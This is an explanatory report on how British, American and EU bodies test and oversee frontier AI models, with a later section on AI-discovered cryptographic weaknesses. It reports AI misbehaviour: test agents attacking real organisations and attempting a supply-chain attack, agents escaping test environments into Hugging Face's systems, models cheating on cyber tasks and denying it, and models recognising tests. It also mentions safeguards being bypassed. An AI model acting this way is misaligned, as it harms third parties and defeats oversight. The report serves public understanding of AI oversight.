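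The British institute has no legal right to see a model before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs complained in 2024 that some developers had not given it their models for testing, despite an agreement at Bletchley. Access has improved since then. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it.

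It is less clear how much companies tell the AI Security Institute about how they build their models. The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms and keep the details secret. By July 2026 the institute was also trying to defeat the systems AI companies use to monitor their models internally, which an outsider could hardly do without the companies' help.

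### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, brings together two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. Some of the changes were very large:

| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for a person with less than a year's experience | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
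| Tests of skills an AI would need to copy itself | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |

The institute had seen no model try to copy itself of its own accord.

On open-ended biology questions, the best models outscored people with doctorates by 60 per cent. The experts scored only 38 per cent, so the models' score works out at about 61 per cent, which is short of mastery.

A more worrying result came from an uplift study in which people with no scientific background wrote instructions for producing a virus in a laboratory. The odds that the instructions would be workable were 4.7 times higher for people using AI than for people with only the internet. The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded (odds of 1 to 4), the AI group's odds would be 4.7 to 4, a success rate of 54 per cent. That is still a big effect, and the margin of error (2.8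 to 7.9 times) makes chance an unlikely explanation, unlike in the small early studies. However, the institute measured how well people could write a procedure, and carrying one out also takes practical skill.

The institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, though some systems took far more work than others. For some types of request, the effort experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

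The AI Security Institute's estimates of progress in hacking were soon out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The institute could not yet tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend.

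### What companies and ministers did with the results

The institute's clearest effect on companies is that they fix the weaknesses it finds. In spring 2026, its red team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and report back.

It is hard to find a model whose release the institute stopped or delayed. Many security experts cited its tests of Mythos, but Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model when the results came out.

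The institute has had a more visible effect on the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a four-page letter, and the next day he read parts of it to a committee of MPs. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

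Burnham then set out four principles:

- People must control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the AI companies, must be able to check how developers manage risks.
- Governments and developers should aim to get the most benefit from AI while keeping it away from people who would misuse it.

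The Prime Minister called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Burnham credited the institute for his intervention, but he also mentioned conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had told him governments needed to step in. The letter reached him the day before he spoke, so he had probably already settled on most of his principles. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, pointed out that the principles resembled those in a report Byrne's committee had published two weeks earlier. The institute gave Burnham a warning from the government's own scientists that he could publish, which carries more weight with the public than a private conversation with Anthropic.

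Burnham also told the MPs that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Reports may have risen so suddenly partly because victims had become more likely to suspect AI.

The institute's experts now work closely with policymakers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was already the prime minister's AI adviser when the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. The National Research Council committee of 1983 would have accepted this closeness but asked for outside review. The institute, however, shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

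### The American centre

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of NIST, the federal agency for technical standards. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. Later that year it joined the British institute in testing OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

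In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its task. It would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing, concentrate on national security threats, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies. The same organisation therefore tests models from American companies and defends those companies' interests abroad.

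Its budget for 2026 is about $10 million. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, the British institute gets almost nine times as much, although most of the leading developers are in the United States.

The centre's best-known evaluation since its change of name concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and the American centre jointly found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

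A biased choice of questions cannot explain a gap as wide as 94 to 8 per cent, but the choice of which models to write about still matters. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre did not need the company's permission, and American companies had no reason to mind the result. If the centre published a harsh report on OpenAI or Anthropic, it could lose cooperation that it depends on.

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering vetting AI models under rules with some similarities to the British approach. By the end of September it had a voluntary arrangement. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reports that the president gathered technology executives to sign a framework for regulating themselves, alongside an order that replaced the term "AI" with "super intelligence". The American centre seems to have changed its name again as a result. In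 October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) referred to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What a test can tell a minister

A single success proves that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it won't takes much more evidence. A model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of behaving well in all of 100 test runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company that runs 10,000 such agents a day could then expect 300 incidents daily.

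The result also depends on how much the tester spends. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's advice to read every estimate of a model's hacking ability together with the computing budget behind it. To see why, suppose an AI agent has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a system each time it tries. With one attempt, it looks nearly harmless. With 50 independent attempts, its chance of getting in at least once is

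1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

A criminal group or a hostile state may be willing to pay for all 50, so a cheap test can mislead a minister badly.

Models can also become more capable after the test. Developers build *scaffolds*, software that lets a model use tools and divide a long job into steps. According to the AI Security Institute, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a standard set of programming tasks by almost 40 per cent. A government that approves a model in January might face a more dangerous product in June, even if nobody retrains the model.

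*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the British institute examined had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating makes a score a poor measure of skill, but an official deciding whether to trust an agent with a bank's computers might learn more from the cheating than from the score.

Models also increasingly recognise tests, as the International AI Safety Report warned, which makes good behaviour in one less reassuring.

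Realistic tests can do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute had been giving agents access to the open internet and turning off some safety filters to copy the conditions a real attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge in July 2026 in which, in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. An agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July and contained the problem about an hour after identifying it.

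This was an embarrassing failure for an organisation that checks other people's safety. But the institute published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, which gives a rate of about 8 per cent. Outsiders could not calculate that rate for OpenAI's agents after the breach of Hugging Face that month. The 8 per cent figure combines several models and covers only one challenge under permissive conditions, so it would be a mistake to apply it to agents in ordinary use.

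The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It was able to resume most of its work by the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But an agent tested without internet access may show less of what it could do for an attacker.

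Tests are most useful to a minister when the decision depends on a comparison. For example, the institute found in July 2026 that recent open models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. If a closed model learns to break into a common type of system in April, defenders can expect criminals to have a free equivalent between August and November. That gives a government a deadline for repairs without requiring an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

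In October the AI Security Institute tested whether developers of AI tools for biology could make open protein models safer by removing dangerous data before training. The method worked, but users might be able to undo it by training the model further. An official could conclude that developers should filter the data, but that filtering alone doesn't justify releasing a dangerous tool.

### The EU's scientific panel

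The EU's panel has legal powers under the AI Act. The Commission appoints up to 60 scientists to it for renewable two-year terms, after consulting a board of member state representatives. Members must have current expertise in AI and be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. These rules are much stricter than those of the United Nations panel.

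The panel can send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, a qualified alert on either of two grounds. It must have reason to suspect that:

1. a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the EU, or
2. a model meets the Act's conditions for *systemic risk*, which broadly means that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

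The second ground partly addresses Newsom's objection to computing thresholds. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. But the panel can ask the AI Office to apply the stricter rules to a model trained with fewer operations, and California's law has no equivalent procedure.

An alert has to describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which suits a warning system. The Commission does not have to agree with the panel. If it decides to act, it has several options:

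- It can demand documents and information from the company.
- It can evaluate the model, and appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so. It can require access to the model and even to its source code.
- It can require the company to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.
- It can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or order the company to withdraw or recall it.
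- It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion, far more than California can impose for a violation. The Commission has had these powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The panel has fewer powers and no laboratory like the British institute's. If it needs information from a company, it has to ask the Commission to request it. The independence rule excludes most of the people who know the newest models best.

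No qualified alert seems to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the panel is failing, since the Commission had held its powers for only four months and had already heard about the year's most serious incidents from the companies themselves.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to a Euronews report that The Next Web summarised. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left their testing environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

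Expert judgement will matter at several points in such an investigation. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. If an agent escaped from a testing environment, someone would have to decide whether the environment was "adequate" by the standards of the time, or whether the escape exposed a weakness no competent engineer would have expected. The Commission could ask members of the scientific panel to judge this. To then restrict a model, it would need an evaluation that raised serious concern.

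The experts' reasoning would also have to survive a legal challenge, because a company can ask the EU's courts to overturn a fine. The British institute can tell a prime minister that it is "highly uncertain" and still influence him, but an investigator who wrote the same about the main facts of a case would probably lose it. Legal force therefore makes it harder to act on the early, incomplete evidence that creates the evidence dilemma.

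Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, the company could say that the duties did not yet apply. The argument is much weaker for a model that was already on sale. Timing may cause another dispute, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained its powers, though the duties had applied since August 2025.

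A narrow reading of the law would leave a large gap, because a law that applies only from release cannot deal with risks that emerge during development. The British institute wrote in October that risks were now emerging at that earlier stage. California's reporting rules missed the same breach for a different reason.

### Two designs compared

| | British and American institutes | EU panel and AI Office |
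|---|---|---|
| Access | Companies grant it voluntarily, often before release | The Commission can demand it and fine a company that refuses |
| Independence | Government staff, some of them from AI companies | Panel members may not have ties to AI providers |
| Legal force | None | An alert can lead to restrictions and fines |
| Openness | They publish many results and keep others private | Members' interests are public, but companies' information is confidential |

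The institutes are better at discovering dangers, because they have daily contact with new models and can publish a result within days, but the European system is better at making a company respond. Britain could learn that a model is unsafe and have no power to stop its release, while the Commission could be unaware of a danger it has the power to act on. They could help each other if the British institute passed its findings to the AI Office, although companies might then show the institute less.

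### Can testers depend on the companies they test?

This last problem is part of a wider objection that an institute will avoid upsetting a company whose permission it needs for testing. The company can refuse access to its next model, and the institute's staff may one day want to work there. Companies can also influence what the public learns. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

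The British government has other ties to the same companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will support its new AI biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government itself is spending. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Both cases could make ministers less willing to quarrel with the institute's partners, though neither involves the institute directly.

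Parliament has had some difficulty questioning the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet it and did not get confirmation until September.

The institute's defenders can point to what it has published. It reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested and that all five models in its study cheated. In September 2026 it wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Ian Hogarth, its chair, sold his Anthropic shares after he joined, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its later value. Companies also have reasons to keep cooperating, because they get skilled testing and would look as if they had something to hide if they suddenly refused access.

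This is good evidence that the institute can embarrass a company without losing access. It doesn't show whether the institute would keep its access if a finding threatened a very profitable release, which hasn't happened because the institute has no power to block one. The findings it keeps private might also be the ones that companies would most object to seeing published.

The government has so far declined to change the arrangement. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding powers. A minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. Onwurah asked in September 2026 whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the breach of Hugging Face. The following month, the institute wrote that it was not seeking to impose requirements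 on developers.

Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models without making it a regulator, and leave decisions about release to someone else. A company could then no longer punish an unwelcome report by withholding its next model. The institute would still need some goodwill from companies, because testers learn a lot from engineers who are willing to explain how a model works.

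## The cryptography reviews of November and December 2026

In November 2026, a group of outside cryptographers took two weeks to judge whether an AI model had found a dangerous weakness in encryption. They could do this because Anthropic, whose model had produced the results, gave them the mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found other weaknesses, which they reported privately to the US government. Almost everyone else had to take officials' word for how serious those were.

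Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that it protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps to secure cars and electrical grids. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve in a useful amount of time.

Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. Cryptographers have known since the mid-1990s that a large one could solve many of these problems. NIST has therefore approved *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary devices but should withstand quantum computers. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for the change. Anthropic's published results concern this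 new encryption, while the unpublished findings concern older encryption that is still in use.

| Date in 2026 | Published results on new encryption | Unpublished findings on older encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Before December | Anthropic shares its results with cryptographers on 16 November | Anthropic and OpenAI report weaknesses to the US government |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes, and the cryptographers publish their assessment | |
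| 2 December | Britain's cybersecurity agency sees no threat to the new encryption | US agencies disclose that the findings exist and urge a faster change |
| 3 December | NIST says it remains confident in its standards | Britain's agency confirms the discovery, and the press reports a pause in research |
| 5 December | | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |
| 8 December | | The National Security Agency disputes reports about the pause |

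### The published results

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) has 21 members, most of them university researchers, who serve in a personal capacity. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group formed amid online rumours that AI had broken encryption, and that there was no public evidence for these rumours.

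Anthropic's results were about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some cryptographic systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems more efficient but may give an attacker more to exploit. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use such lattices. Anthropic's model found a quantum method for solving certain structured-lattice problems. As the problems get bigger, the computation the method needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

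A method whose step count grows slowly can still take too many steps to be practical at the sizes people use. For example, an old method might take 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one *n* to the power of 10 × log₂ *n*. These formulas are invented, though the new one grows in the same general way as Anthropic's.

| Size *n* | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁶⁴⁰ steps |
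| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps |

The new method easily beats older attacks on the largest problem but is of no practical use on the smallest. NIST's two standards keep the relevant size fixed at 256 and get stronger by adding more components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though they too are far beyond what anyone can carry out.

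CIRG still expected someone to improve the attack in the near future, and it could not say whether the improvements would reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them.

CIRG's advice allowed for both possibilities. It said organisations should keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because their existing systems can be broken with far fewer quantum resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a method quickly. CIRG urged NIST to standardise a wider variety of methods, even if some are less efficient.

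Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed that the results did not threaten post-quantum cryptography and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables. On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its standards. Three bodies had now reached compatible conclusions within about two and a half weeks of the first disclosure to the cryptographers.

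Anyone who doubts the CIRG's reviews can check the papers. One CIRG member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design both of the standards under review. That would be a serious worry if the public had only his opinion, but other cryptographers can repeat the cost estimate. The group used AI models to help with that estimate, but the margin is so large that a modest mistake would not change the conclusion.

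### The unpublished findings

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, issued a joint statement with two other federal bodies. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

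A threat to encryption can justify hurrying even if it isn't immediate, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Suppose a government's messages must stay secret for 10 years and it needs 4 years to change its encryption. A message it sends just before the change is at risk if anyone can break the old encryption within 14 years from now.

The agencies did not name the affected systems. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work. He would not say which algorithms it affected or whether it involved quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British had learned of the discovery from their American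 partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. His agency left its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems unchanged, though he stressed that such deadlines "aren't optional".

In their joint statement, published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies agreed with the government that there was no immediate threat and added that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

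The public therefore heard the same reassurance from American officials, British officials and the companies. This is weaker support than three independent reviews would be, because the NSA learned of the weaknesses from the companies, the British learned of them from the Americans, and nobody has said how much checking either government did. NIST's expression of confidence adds little support because, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, it seems to cover only the published lattice work.

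The companies' actions on their own systems are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they would be unlikely to do for a trivial problem. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company "was briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". He said he could not yet give all the details.

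### Experts without the evidence

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* shows how secrecy limited outside review. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton said that, as he understood it, AI had found theoretical weaknesses with no current practical use. Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London listed three possible explanations: a better attack with ordinary computers, a better attack with quantum computers, or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors. He said an efficient attack with ordinary computers would be fairly serious because nobody would have to wait for a quantum computer to use it. He said no public information made any of the three more or less plausible.

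Postlethwaite's answer is less satisfying but more useful, because it shows an official how little an outside expert can contribute without the findings. It also gives the official something to rely on, since all three explanations support moving to post-quantum cryptography. A hospital or a bank can therefore start without knowing which explanation is correct, but it cannot tell whether to spend the next six months on the move at the expense of other security work.

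Experts who know more may be unable to share it. Soghoian understands that they are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. If so, outsiders can't tell from a cryptographer's silence whether that person knows more than they do.

Others speculated to fill the gap. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that specialists saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and knock important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST to speak for the government, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

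### Should the research slow down?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. Three days later Reuters reported that Google had done the same, in a story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said the NSA was considering further rules, which might require people in the AI industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and make companies limit what their customers can do.

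The NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues against a slowdown in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries may find them first. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement and added that people come to trust cryptographic systems when repeated attempts to break them fail. Both companies have a commercial interest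 in continuing, but Goldwasser's argument doesn't depend on their motives.

One argument for restriction is that an attacker could use a published method within days, while governments and companies need years to replace their encryption. Another is that every new finding could be stolen, even if nobody publishes it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results.

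These arguments support keeping a known weakness secret for a while more strongly than they support stopping the search for others. Secrecy gives defenders time to make repairs, but halting the search gives them time only if nobody else is searching, and it leaves them unaware of what to repair. One of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are moving unusually fast, may need about seven months to change their own systems. If the estimates are right, a halt would not give even those two companies enough time. But the estimates concern the general ability of AI models, and a rival with an equally good model might look in the wrong place for years.

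A rule that gave the NSA the first look would create another problem. The agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so it could have a reason to keep a weakness secret after defenders needed to know. The government has a process for weighing such choices, but Soghoian thinks it is tilted towards secrecy. He also expects restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the work anyway. The US government tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that industry and independent experts think research controls would harm national security.

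Clearances would also change who can review the findings. At least five of CIRG's 21 members work at institutions outside the United States, in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France, and might have trouble getting a clearance. According to one of the Reuters sources, some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. The government could reduce this problem by clearing a small, permanent group of reviewers, including people from allied countries, and letting them publish how serious they think the weaknesses are without the technical details. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would not be the people who found the weaknesses or might want to use them.

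### Why agreement came quickly

The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that Anthropic's lattice proofs are machine-checked. A program called Lean verified each logical step, so reviewers did not have to spend months checking the argument for mistakes. They still had to confirm that the theorems meant what Anthropic said, and to work out what resources an attack on real systems would require. Lean's verification could not show whether someone will find a better attack next year.

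Nobody has a comparable proof that people can keep control of an advanced AI system. The evidence comes mostly from incidents and from tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure loss of control. Cryptographers can compare two attacks by counting operations, but AI specialists can disagree about whether the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was a loss of control at all.

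CIRG was new, but it drew on a field whose researchers had been attacking their own systems for decades and already agreed on what would count as a good attack. Many capable researchers study loss of control too, but they disagree about more basic questions, such as whether advanced AI will tend to resist being switched off, and they have had only a few years of experiments on capable systems to settle them.

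NIST also had a clear task. It was responsible for the standards in question, had published a plan in October for replacing the old ones, and could respond to the new findings by revising its deadlines. Government testing institutes study loss of control of AI, but no standards body has set a test that an AI system must pass before people can rely on keeping control of it.

Governments could act on the unpublished findings without showing anyone a proof, largely because a replacement for the old encryption already existed. According to Whitehouse, about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already used post-quantum encryption. An official worried about loss of control can restrict an AI model or delay its release, but cannot tell a company to switch to an equally capable system that experts trust to stay under control.
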